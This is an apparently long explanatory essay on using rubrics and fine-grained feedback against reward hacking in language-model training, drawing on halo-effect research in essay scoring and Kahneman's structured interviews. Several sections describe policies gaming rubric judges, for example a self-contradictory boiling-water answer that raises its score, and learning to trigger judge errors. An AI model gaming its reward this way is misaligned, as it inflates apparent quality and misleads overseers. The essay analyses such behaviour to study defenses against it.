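# Rubrics and fine-grained feedback as a defense against the exploitation of raters

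## From overall ratings and criterion scores to a training signal

Fine-grained feedback means judging a piece of work on several named points instead of giving it one overall mark. Teachers use it for essays and employers for job interviews. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, use it too. They train these models on judgments of their answers, and a model can learn to please whoever does the judging without answering any better. A confident tone, a longer answer, or a persuasive but wrong argument may be enough. One proposed defense is to score each answer point by point or mark the passages where it goes wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports on four recent commercial models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, that describe something similar in training or data preparation.

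### How a rating changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters, usually billions of numbers, determine how likely each next token is, and training adjusts them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic method for doing this with ratings. Developers first teach a model to answer questions. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developers use those comparisons to build a reward model, a second language model that takes a question and an answer and returns one number estimating how good people would find the answer. Finally, the original model, now called the policy, writes answers to a large set of questions. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

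The reward is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. It can come from a reward model, but it often comes from a judge, a language model that developers instruct to score answers. Some papers call the judge a verifier.

In its simplest form the update is a product of two things:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the question and y for the answer. The gradient on the right is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. A, the advantage, measures how much better the answer scored than an average one, so the update makes the answer more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. Two algorithms are common in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates the average score with an extra learned model and limits how far the policy can move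 in one update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces that extra model with a group of answers that the policy generates to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model.

In the usual set-up, each answer gets one reward, and the policy receives only that number. If one answer scores well because it is correct and another scores just as well because it opens with a compliment the judge likes, the update favors both equally. The judging therefore has to be right before the reward is set, because nothing later in the process will distinguish the two answers.

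### One answer, four kinds of score

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, illustrate their method with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. Suppose a model replies:

> Great question! Water takes longer to boil in the mountains. The air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a lower temperature.

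The middle sentence is false. On the same heat, water boils sooner in the mountains because its boiling point is lower there. Food takes longer to cook in it, which probably explains the confusion. The last sentence is true, and would have led to the right answer if the model had followed it through.

A holistic rating is one overall score or preference for the whole answer. A hurried reader could easily give the reply about water 8 out of 10, since it is friendly and fluent and gives a reason. The alternatives break the judgment into parts. A criterion is one named requirement that the rater judges separately, and a rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights. The rater may grade each criterion on a scale or answer only yes or no, in which case the rubric is a checklist. A span label applies to part of the text rather than to one aspect of quality. The rater marks a passage and records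 what kind of error it contains. Marks for the reply about water might look like this.

| Way of scoring | Marks for the reply |
|---|---|
| Holistic rating | 8 out of 10 |
| Rubric with graded criteria | Accuracy 2 of 5, explanation 4 of 5, clarity 5 of 5 |
| Checklist | Says water boils sooner: no. Says the boiling temperature is lower: yes. Gives air pressure as the cause: yes. Avoids false claims: no |
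| Span labels | "Great question!": irrelevant. "Water takes longer to boil in the mountains": factual error |

An answer meets three items on the checklist by including something (presence criteria) and meets "Avoids false claims" by leaving something out (an absence criterion). Omissions are hard to record with span labels because a missing fact has no passage to mark, so Wu and colleagues have their annotators record missing information for the answer as a whole.

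The reader's overall impression can still affect scores on the graded rubric. Someone who liked the reply might give it 4 for accuracy without quite noticing that liking it influenced the score. This is the halo effect, in which an overall impression or one striking feature influences the scores for separate qualities. Psychologists have measured it since 1920.

### Turning a rubric into one number

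Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the separate scores have to come back together. The common way is a normalized weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight of criterion i is w_i, and s_i is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide by the total weight so that rewards stay comparable between questions whose rubrics differ in length or weighting. They sort criteria into four classes and give them weights of 1.0 (essential), 0.7 (important), 0.3 (optional) and 0.9 (pitfall, a common mistake that the answer should avoid). With those weights, the checklist for the water question becomes:

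| Criterion | w | s | w × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that water comes to the boil sooner at altitude | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says that water boils at a lower temperature there | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Gives lower air pressure as the cause | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Avoids false claims about boiling | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.9 | | 1.0 |

The reward is 1.0 / 2.9, or about 0.34, which is justifiably much lower than 8 out of 10.

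Variants of the formula differ less than their notation suggests. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow negative weights for undesirable properties and credit the answer with the size of the weight when it avoids the property, which is equivalent to the pitfall row above. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives every criterion equal weight, so the reward is the fraction of criteria that the answer meets. With the same verdicts as before but equal weights, the reply about water gets 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

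Summing the scores also loses information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of met and unmet criteria can produce the same reward, and the example contains such a pair. The answer "Water boils sooner in the mountains because it is closer to the sun" meets the first criterion and fails the other three, so its reward is also 1.0 / 2.9. Training would favor this answer, which is right for a bad reason, as much as the other, which is wrong despite a good reason. Combining scores so that success on one criterion can make up for failure on another is called compensatory aggregation. There are also non-compensatory methods, in which some failures cannot be made up elsewhere.

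### Two claims in one defense

People who recommend rubrics as protection against the exploitation of raters are making two claims, and usually make them together.

One claim is that narrower questions make ratings more accurate, because they leave less room for impression and style to sway the rater. A warm greeting can somewhat influence whether a rater judges a reply to be good, but it has little or no influence on whether the rater finds that the reply says water boils sooner. Gunjal and colleagues argue that reward models built from overall preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. The benefit of narrower questions is a matter of degree, though. "Is the explanation clear?" is narrower than "Is this good?" but still leaves plenty of room for style to sway the rater.

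The other claim is that a policy trained to raise the combined score cannot do so easily without improving the whole answer. This depends mostly on how much effort it takes to raise the score without that improvement. Kleinberg (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, observes that some effort to raise a score is real improvement rather than gaming, and that the scoring rule affects which kind is rewarded. One result in that work favors the weighted sum: if any reasonable scoring rule can bring about the desired kind of effort, a simple linear one can. But for some kinds of effort no reasonable rule will work, and the theorem doesn't help a rubric writer who has picked the wrong features to score.

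When the training claim fails, the result is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward while moving away from what the designers meant the reward to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between an answer's true quality, which nobody observes directly, and the proxy reward that stands in for it. The paper connects this gap with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a stricter definition: the proxy must correlate with true quality on the behavior of some ordinary starting policy, and optimizing the proxy must leave true quality lower than it was at the start. A policy that inflates its reward but still improves slightly does not meet this definition.

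### Why accurate scoring is not enough

Evidence for the accuracy claim nearly always comes from a fixed set of answers. Researchers collect essays, interviews or model outputs, have raters score them in two ways, and check which scores are closer to the truth. The people or models who produced those answers were not trying to raise that particular score. Training a model on the score changes the answers it produces. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because the two are correlated under ordinary human driving. Once self-driving cars optimize for speed, the correlation breaks down and total commuting time increases. Measuring the correlation more carefully on ordinary drivers would not have revealed this.

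The same thing can happen to the water rubric. Suppose the policy produces this answer: "Water takes longer to boil in the mountains, though it also comes to the boil sooner. The air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a lower temperature." A judge who takes the criteria one at a time has to agree that the answer says water boils sooner. The reward rises from 0.34 to 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69. If the other answers in a GRPO group are still at 0.34, the update makes this one more likely. If the rubric's writer had left out the pitfall, the total weight would be 2.0 and the self-contradictory answer would get full marks. The accuracy claim still holds, because the judge answered every narrow question correctly, but the training claim fails, because the reward rose without the answer becoming more useful to a reader who wants to know about boiling water.

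Judges make mistakes, and a policy trained on their scores tends to learn to trigger them. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict on 95 of every 100 criteria when it reads ordinary answers. If the five errors have a common trigger, such as a sentence that mentions the right topic without making the required statement, a policy that learns to write such sentences will cause the error much more often than one time in twenty, and the 95 percent figure will no longer apply. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the policy scores higher on new questions too, but the higher scores no longer reflect progress toward the goal. Testing on fresh questions with the same judge and the same kind of rubric therefore does not expose the problem.

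A rubric can also leave out qualities that matter. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow a model from the economics of employment contracts, in which an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let w_i be the true importance of quality i, r_i its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which the reward drives behavior. The agent then acts as if a covered quality had importance λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i, and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)w_i. If λ is one half and the rubric's weights are perfect, so that r_i equals w_i, covered qualities keep their full importance and uncovered ones lose half of theirs. Wang and Huang prove that effort on the uncovered qualities cannot exceed what the ideal division would give them, and that overall quality falls short of the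 ideal. They present this as showing that reward hacking is inevitable, which seems too strong if "reward hacking" has the meaning that Laidlaw and colleagues give it. The shortfall is relative to the best possible use of effort, and a trained model could fall short of that and still be better than it was before training. The model does predict which qualities will be neglected, and since formatting takes little effort and factual accuracy takes a lot, as they remark, an incomplete rubric can do considerable harm.

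Holistic ratings are also proxies, and the theorem applies to them too. But a rater who gives an overall mark can take off points for anything that looks wrong, including faults nobody foresaw, whereas a rater with a checklist can only score the listed criteria. This restriction keeps charm out of the score, but it also keeps out unlisted faults, so a change that helps the accuracy claim may hurt the training claim.

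Testing the training claim therefore requires a different experiment. Researchers must train a policy on the combined score and then have its answers assessed by evaluators that did not supply the reward. These can be human experts, stronger judges, or a rubric-free judge, which picks the better of two answers without seeing the rubric. Separate evaluators are needed because, as Mahmoud and colleagues write, the policy learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which is not the same as learning to do what the rubric's author wanted. The training judge's scores alone would not show which the policy had learned.

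## One essay rater for four traits, or a different rater for each

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike analyzed ratings that army officers had given their men. The officers scored each man separately on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and Thorndike found the correlations between these scores "too high and too even". (A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.) Bingham and Freyd repeat some of his figures in *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual from the 1920s. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets, and the intelligence scores correlated .51 with the scores for physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. Intelligence may well help a man to lead, but it has much less to do with his physique, and the correlation with physique was still almost as high.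 Eight judges also rated the cadets on general ability as an officer and on flying, a very specialized skill, and the correlation between those two ratings averaged .67.

Thorndike attributed the pattern to the officers' general opinion of each man, and he named the halo effect. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) recount in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* that he had seen the same pattern in ratings from 1915.

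Bingham and Freyd already offered a partial remedy in *Procedures in employment psychology*, which advises raters to judge everyone on one ability before moving on to the next. Admissions researchers now call this horizontal scoring, and *The development and psychometric properties of a measure* recommends it for written applications to a university course. A more drastic version gives each quality to a different rater, so that a rater's opinion of someone's character can't affect that person's score for intelligence.

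### True halo and illusory halo

Correlated scores may still be correct. A student who organizes an essay well probably develops ideas well too, so a rater with perfect judgment would also produce correlated scores. Psychologists call this correlation true halo, and they use illusory halo for the extra correlation that raters introduce. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) argued that research had never properly separated the two. They rejected or questioned most of the traditional account, including the assumptions that halo is common, inflates correlations and does harm. They proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research.

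The objection applies to Thorndike's figures. A correlation of .51 between intelligence and physique looks suspicious, but we can't tell from the ratings alone what it should have been. That requires a second set of scores for the same people or essays, collected so that a rater's score for one trait can't influence their score for another.

### Two thousand essays, scored both ways

The testing company Pearson had enough staff to assign different raters to each trait. In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012) gave 2,000 student responses to a seventh-grade writing prompt to six groups of 40 raters. Four groups each scored a single trait: development of ideas, organization, voice, or conventions (spelling, grammar and the like). A fifth group scored all four traits, and a sixth gave one holistic score. Every scale ran from 0 to 3. All raters had the same training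 and had to match expert scores at least 80 percent of the time on two of three sets of test essays. For each essay, the researchers picked two raters at random from each group and added their scores.

The correlations between traits came out as follows.

| Pair of traits | Separate raters | Same rater |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | .56 | .73 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 |
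| Organization and voice | .63 | .75 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 |
| Organization and conventions | .52 | .65 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 |
| Average | .54 | .67 |

Every correlation is higher when the same person scores both traits. Lai and colleagues estimate that halo may account for 16 to 24 percent of the same-rater correlations. In the group that scored every trait, voice scores correlated .75 with organization scores, but only .61 with the specialist group's voice scores for the same essays. These raters' voice scores were therefore easier to predict from their own organization scores than from other trained raters' voice scores.

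The raters who scored all four traits also agreed less with one another. The correlation between two raters scoring the same trait, a common measure of reliability, ranged from .47 to .55 in the specialist groups and from .39 to .49 in the group that scored all four. It was lower in that group for every trait, with the largest difference for voice (.39, compared with .47 among specialists).

Random error weakens correlations, so if a rater's errors on two traits are independent, the correlation between the traits can't be higher than the geometric mean of their reliabilities. When two raters' scores are added, the reliability of the sum is 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the two raters. For the raters who scored all four traits, the reliability is .60 for development and .65 for organization, so the correlation between those traits should be at most about .62. The actual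 correlation was .73. The correlations of voice with development and with organization exceed their limits by similar margins, while those involving conventions are below their limits or within about .01 of them.

True halo cannot produce a figure above the ceiling, so the raters' errors must have been correlated. A rater who was too generous about an essay's organization tended to be too generous about its voice as well. Halo error would cause this, but so would general leniency, and the calculation does not separate the two. The qualifying test presumably excluded the most lenient and the harshest raters, so leniency is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

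Pearson did not assign raters to groups at random, which weakens the comparison. In the group that scored only development, 85 percent of raters were under 60, compared with 40 percent in the group that scored everything. Lai and colleagues know of no evidence that age affects scoring quality, and the groups were similar in gender, race and rate of exact agreement. The groups could still have differed in some other way, but that difference would have to make a person's scores for different traits more alike, and scoring all the traits together is a much more obvious explanation.

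The experiment also had no outside measure of the essays' true quality, so it provides better evidence about the independence of the scores than about their accuracy. Scoring the traits separately did not greatly improve agreement. Two raters gave an essay the same holistic mark 52 percent of the time. On separate trait scores, raters who scored all four traits agreed 54 to 60 percent of the time, and those who specialized in one agreed 56 to 61 percent of the time.

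### What the two sets of raters had in common

Lai and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in each score into a part due to the trait, a part due to the scoring method (whether a rater scored one trait or all four), and random error. If halo exists, the method part should be large for raters who scored all four traits.

The method factor for the raters who scored all four traits was very large, with a variance of 12.21, while the four trait factors had variances between 2.15 and 2.91. These variances depend on the model's scale, but combining them with the model's weights for each factor gives rough percentages. The trait accounts for about 20 to 25 percent of the variation in the specialists' scores. In the scores from raters who marked all four traits, it accounts for less than 10 percent for development, organization and voice, and about 19 percent for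 conventions. Taken literally, these figures mean that a mark for voice from one of those raters contained hardly any information about voice in particular.

But in the model, the specialists' scores also had a method factor, with a variance of 4.74, about twice that of a typical trait. If the factor measured only how a rater's scores for an essay influence each other, it shouldn't have appeared here, because each specialist gave an essay only one score. Lai and colleagues call the result "somewhat odd". The two method factors also correlated at .91, although they came from different people's scores.

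Those people had the essays in common. Part of the common factor is probably general writing ability, which would raise all four traits and is true halo. Another part could be a feature of the text, such as careful spelling, that impresses everybody and affects scores it shouldn't. The model cannot separate these, so the 12.21 should not be read as an amount of illusory halo. The increase from .54 to .67 is easier to interpret because it comes from the same essays rated under two arrangements.

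The separate-rater design partly answers Murphy and colleagues. It supplies the comparison that Thorndike lacked, and it shows that having one rater score every trait adds correlation that the essays alone do not explain. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015), in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, the journal version of the study, describe this added correlation as illusory halo. But the remaining correlation of .54 is not a clean measure of true halo, because a specialist in organization still reads the whole essay and forms an impression of it. If forty specialists in organization and forty in voice tend to form the same impression for the same bad reason, their scores will be correlated even though no one scored two traits.

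Using separate raters didn't make the four traits very distinct either. After correcting the specialists' scores for random error, Lai and colleagues estimated a correlation of .99 between organization and voice, .87 between development and voice, and .82 between development and organization. They concluded that the scores distinguish at best two things, conventions and everything else, and even those two correlated at .85. A school that paid for separate raters of organization and voice would get something close to two ratings of the same quality. That may be worth having, but people would probably expect a rubric with four headings to measure four different qualities.

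### Planted spelling errors

An experimenter can avoid much of the confusion between true and illusory halo by changing one quality of a text and leaving the others alone. Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, did this with four argumentative essays by school students learning English. They made two versions of each essay with the same arguments, paragraphs and choice of words, but one version had about one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and the other had seven. Fifty-one trainee teachers each read four essays, two with few errors and two with many, and scored them on a holistic scale and seven separate traits.

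The spelling score dropped from 3.18 to 1.78 on a four-level scale, as it should have. Scores also dropped for five of the six traits that were officially unrelated to spelling.

| Trait | Few errors | Many errors | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 2.74 | 2.31 | 1.10 |
| Grammar | 2.82 | 2.24 | 0.86 |
| Overall task completion | 2.73 | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| Body of the essay | 2.78 | 2.46 | 0.57 |
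| Support of arguments | 2.84 | 2.64 | 0.32 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 2.72 | 2.55 | 0.29 (not significant) |

The effect size d measures the drop relative to the spread of the scores, and 0.5 is conventionally considered medium. Some of the larger drops may be justified. A missing full stop between two sentences could reasonably count as bad grammar, and a reader may doubt that someone who writes "midication" has a good command of the word. The lower scores for the body of the essay and the support of arguments are harder to justify, because the paragraphs and arguments were identical. Those effects are smaller, which suggests that the spillover is strongest between criteria that are close in meaning.

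Using a rubric did not prevent any of this, even though it gave these trainees detailed descriptions of every level. Humphry and Heldsinger cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn, in which people graded a piece of writing once with a rubric and once without. Even with the rubric, the writing's mechanical features influenced them more than its content did.

In a second experiment, Jansen and colleagues warned 30 of 66 new trainees that, according to research, spelling errors strongly influence teachers when they assess the quality of a text. The other 36 read only a request to judge in a balanced and fair way. Across both groups, the planted errors this time lowered all six unrelated scores. The warning significantly reduced the effect on three of them: support of arguments (d = 0.80 for the reduction), vocabulary (0.48) and overall task completion (0.46). It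 made practically no difference for the body of the essay (0.06). The tests were one-sided and the groups small, so the pattern across traits may not mean much, but the warning is easy to add because it is a single sentence on a screen.

A warning has to name the distraction, so somebody must already have identified it. A warning may also reduce halo without making the scores more accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to training against rating errors, training in accurate rating, both, or neither, and had them evaluate people on videotape. Training against errors reduced halo but left accuracy unchanged. Training in accuracy improved accuracy, but adding training against errors made the ratings worse than accuracy training alone. Raters can always make their scores less correlated by spreading them out arbitrarily. Jansen's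 experiment is less vulnerable to this, since a smaller gap between the scores for two versions of the same argument is an improvement in itself, but it does not establish that the warned trainees came closer to an expert's scores.

### When the rubric itself produces the pattern

Halo may come from the rubric's design as well as from raters and texts. Humphry and Heldsinger worked on a state writing test in Western Australia that about 87,000 students took each year. About 200 raters scored the stories on nine criteria, one of which was an overall judgment. The rubric was a grid, as most are, and nearly all of its criteria had the same eight levels, from 0 to 7.

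The totals clustered around 9, 18 and 27, which are the totals for a student who gets 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55 percent of students had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. The same students' reading and mathematics results showed no such clusters. In one large high school, roughly 40 percent of the students had totals between 25 and 29, so the nine scores did little to tell them apart.

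This looked like an ordinary halo effect, so the researchers tested the usual remedy. Twenty-seven raters marked 632 stories, each scoring a single criterion without seeing anyone else's scores, so nine people contributed to each student's result. The apparent halo persisted. Humphry and Heldsinger took this to rule out a general impression as the main cause. That conclusion seems hasty, because nine people who read the same story can form similar impressions of it, as Jansen's trainees did with badly spelled essays. The result does rule out the influence of one person's nine scores on each other.

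The researchers next looked at the rubric's wording. A story needed a beginning and a complication to reach level 2 for form, which almost automatically gave it the two or more connected ideas required for level 2 in organization. A careful rater would therefore give the same score for both traits, because the descriptions covered nearly the same thing. The researchers rewrote the overlapping descriptions and had 20 raters mark 300 stories, but this reduced the pattern only modestly.

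The remaining possible explanation was the grid. Humphry and Heldsinger argue that there is no reason for every aspect of writing to have the same number of recognizable levels. If a rubric has eight levels for something in which people can see only three, raters have to invent distinctions, and an easy way to do that is to repeat the score from the previous row. A team therefore compared about 100 sample stories and gave each criterion as many levels as they could distinguish, including seven for vocabulary and three for paragraphing. The three clusters had appeared in each of the five years before the change. They were gone in the next version of the test, which about 72,000 students took, and did not return in the three years after the change.

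The redesign clearly caused the new distribution, given the number of students and how abrupt the change was. It is less certain that the raters were now judging each criterion independently. The team had replaced or split several criteria as well as changing the number of levels. Also, once paragraphing stops at 2 while vocabulary goes up to 6, even a rater who works entirely from a general impression can no longer give a good story the same number on every criterion, so the totals would spread out anyway. Humphry and Heldsinger report that the new scores correlated .92 with a ranking that 20 judges produced by comparing stories in pairs. This is good evidence that the total measures overall quality, but it is no evidence about the separate criteria, because the total would correlate just as well if all nine scores reflected the same accurate overall impression.

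### Why averaging leaves the impression in

Someone who only needs a total might hope that all this cancels out. Each criterion score contains some error, and the average of many scores usually contains less error than any one of them. That is true of independent errors, but the error from an impression is the same in every score. Write the score on criterion k as

$$x_k = t_k + h\,g + e_k$$

where t_k is the true quality, g is the rater's impression of the whole piece, h is how strongly the impression affects each score, and e_k is an independent random error. Suppose for now that the impression is unrelated to true quality. Averaging over K criteria gives the average true quality, plus hg, plus the average of the random errors. The variance of the error is then

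$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x} - \bar{t}) = h^2\sigma_g^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}$$

Only the second term shrinks as criteria are added. If h is 0.5 and both variances are 1, the error variance is 1.25 with one criterion and 0.35 with ten, and it never falls below 0.25, however long the rubric is. Splitting the judgment into ten criteria therefore removes most of the error, but the share caused by the impression rises from a fifth to more than two thirds.

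With a different rater for each criterion, the result depends on where the impressions come from. Let each rater's impression be c + u_k, where c comes from the text and affects everybody in the same way, and u_k is peculiar to the rater. The error variance becomes

$$h^2\left(\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{K}\right) + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}$$

The personal part now averages out along with the random errors, but the common part stays. The table uses the same numbers as before and keeps the total variance of the impression at 1.

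| Criteria (K) | One rater for all | Separate raters, impressions entirely personal | Separate raters, impressions half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 |

If the impressions are entirely shared, separate raters do no better than one rater, and the first column of results applies to both. Adding more raters for each criterion does not remove the shared part either. Jansen's first experiment averaged over 51 readers, and the spelling penalty remained. Confident wording in a language model's answers could have the same effect, since every reader sees it. If the raters are language models, copies of one model may share impressions that different people would not.

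Assuming that the impression is unrelated to quality is often too pessimistic. Suppose instead that the impression g is exactly the average true quality. The average score is then (1 + h) times the true average, plus the usual random error. Halo stretches the scale but leaves the random error unchanged, so the ranking of the essays becomes slightly more reliable. This is one way to understand Murphy and colleagues' doubts about whether halo does harm. An examiner who needs only a ranking may lose nothing, but a teacher who wants to tell a student what to work on will get a misleadingly flat profile.

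When an examiner's scores train a model, however, the policy can learn to change the impression without changing the quality. In the formula, raising the shared impression by one unit raises the average score by h, or 0.5, whatever the number of criteria. Raising the true quality of one criterion by one unit raises the average by 1/K, which is 0.25 with four criteria and 0.1 with ten. With a longer rubric, each real improvement therefore raises the score by less relative to a better impression, unless the narrower questions also reduce h. Separate raters reduce the influence of any one rater's tastes, which a policy might otherwise learn to satisfy, but they don't protect against a feature that impresses all of them. Protecting against such a feature requires reducing h.

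## Structured assessment in hiring and business decisions

In 1955 the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on judgment, to design an interview for combat recruits. He was then a young lieutenant with a first degree in psychology and mathematics. The army's interviewers would talk to a recruit until they had a sense of how good a soldier he would be, and then give him a single final score. Kahneman had just read *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl on studies that compared formulas with professional intuition. In a conversation with Duke, *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, he recalled that the book left him thinking that "you should not trust your intuitions too much".

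### The army interview

Kahneman chose six traits: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independent thought, and what people then called "masculine pride". Each trait had its own set of factual questions, which interviewers could phrase in their own words. They scored each trait before asking about the next.

He insisted on this order because in an ordinary interview, he told Duke, interviewers form an impression very quickly and spend the remaining time justifying it, so the rest of the conversation adds little. Writing down separate scores at the end would not help, because people who have already reached a conclusion tend to give scores that support it.

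The interviewers hated the new method, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, Kahneman asked them to complete the six ratings his way, then close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

Some months later, the army's data on the recruits showed that the average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old interview had. To Kahneman's surprise, the closing intuitive rating was just as valid as the average and contained information the average lacked. The army therefore adopted a final score that combined the two. The published retellings give no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to know how large these differences were.

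Combining two equally good predictors is worthwhile if they don't duplicate each other. If each has a correlation v with later performance and they correlate r with each other, their average has the validity

$$v\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

If v is .30 and r is .60, the combined score has a validity of about .34. If the closing rating had repeated the six scores, r would have been 1 and the army would have gained nothing by including it.

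The new interview introduced fixed traits, factual questions, separate scores and an average all at once, and any of these could have produced the improvement. The averaging is the least likely cause, since interviewers who used their intuition after the six ratings did equally well.

### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

More than sixty years later, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, proposed much the same procedure for company boards and investors. They call it the Mediating Assessments Protocol, or MAP. A mediating assessment is a rating of one aspect of a decision, which people make before they judge the whole. For a company that is thinking of buying a competitor, the steps are these:

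1. The team investigating the deal lists a handful of key assessments in advance, such as cost savings, hidden liabilities and cultural fit.
2. The team writes a chapter on each and ends it with a rating of how strongly the evidence in that chapter argues for or against the deal. The rating ignores the other chapters and also ignores how important the topic is.
3. The board goes through the chapters in order. Members consider each rating individually, then as a group, and either accept or change it.
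4. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole until every rating is final, unless a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud turns up.
5. The board looks at all the ratings side by side, discusses the deal as a whole, and votes.

The last step involves no formula. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights because executives reject them and because criteria may interact in ways a sum would miss. They recommend evaluating make-or-break matters first. If a new technology may not work at all, for example, executives can assess its time to market later. Kahneman said in an interview that the NZ Herald carried that the purpose is "basically to delay intuition".

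The article's main example is a venture capital firm it calls VC Co. The firm's partners worried that an impressive product demonstration would improve their opinion of the founders, so they now rate the two separately. They also compare each founder with dozens of others they have met, instead of asking whether she is "an A, a B, or a C". If her technical skills put her level with the best half dozen, she gets a high percentile score for that quality, whatever they think of her resilience. The partners say that the protocol saves time and has led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. The article adds that quantitative effects "will take years to assess".

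There seems to be no other direct evidence, such as a published study comparing boards that use the protocol with boards that don't. The partners' satisfaction is weak evidence, because the unstructured interviewers in the army were satisfied with their method too. The case for MAP therefore rests on an analogy with hiring. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony say dozens of studies have found structured interviews more accurate than unstructured ones.

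The protocol's effect on noise, which is variation between judgments that ought to be identical, would be easier to test. Reducing noise is MAP's primary objective, according to a passage from the 2021 book *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein, that *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* reproduces. A company could give the same file to two groups of directors, one using the protocol and one not, and see which group's members agree more. This would take weeks rather than years, though closer agreement would not prove that the decisions were better.

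### Splitting a judgment and combining the parts

Kahneman has recommended different final steps on different occasions. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he tells employers to score six traits in order, add up the scores, and hire the person with the highest total "even if there is another one whom you like better" (quoted in Clennett, 2024, *recruiters have much to thank daniel kahneman for although its mostly ignored*). This leaves out the closing rating that had worked well in the army, whereas MAP has a closing judgment but no sum.

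| Procedure | Separate scores? | How the parts become one judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Old army interview | No | Overall impression |
| Army interview, average | Yes | Formula |
| Army interview, closing rating | Yes | Intuition |
| Army interview, final score | Yes | Formula that includes the intuitive rating |
| Hiring advice of 2011 | Yes | Formula |
| MAP | Yes | Discussion and vote |

Splitting a judgment into parts and combining the parts by formula are separate steps, and people often credit one with the success of the other. A test of splitting would compare overall impressions with the intuitive judgments that similar people make after scoring the parts. A test of combining would compare a formula's totals with experts' intuitive judgments, using the same information about each candidate. There is a large literature on combining and much less on splitting.

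### Simple sums against experts

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed the evidence on combining information. A linear model does this by taking a weighted sum. Dawes calls the model proper if its weights are chosen to fit known outcomes as closely as possible, and improper if they are chosen any other way, such as by making them all equal.

In one study, Dawes used ratings that faculty members gave 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated .19 with these later ones, although only 23 students had committee ratings on a comparable scale. Dawes then took the test scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity from each student's application, put them on a common scale by standardizing them, and added them with equal weights. The sum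 correlated .48 with the later ratings.

Dawes gives the same comparison for four other tasks. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Formula fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
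| Student grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of ellipses (laboratory task) | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

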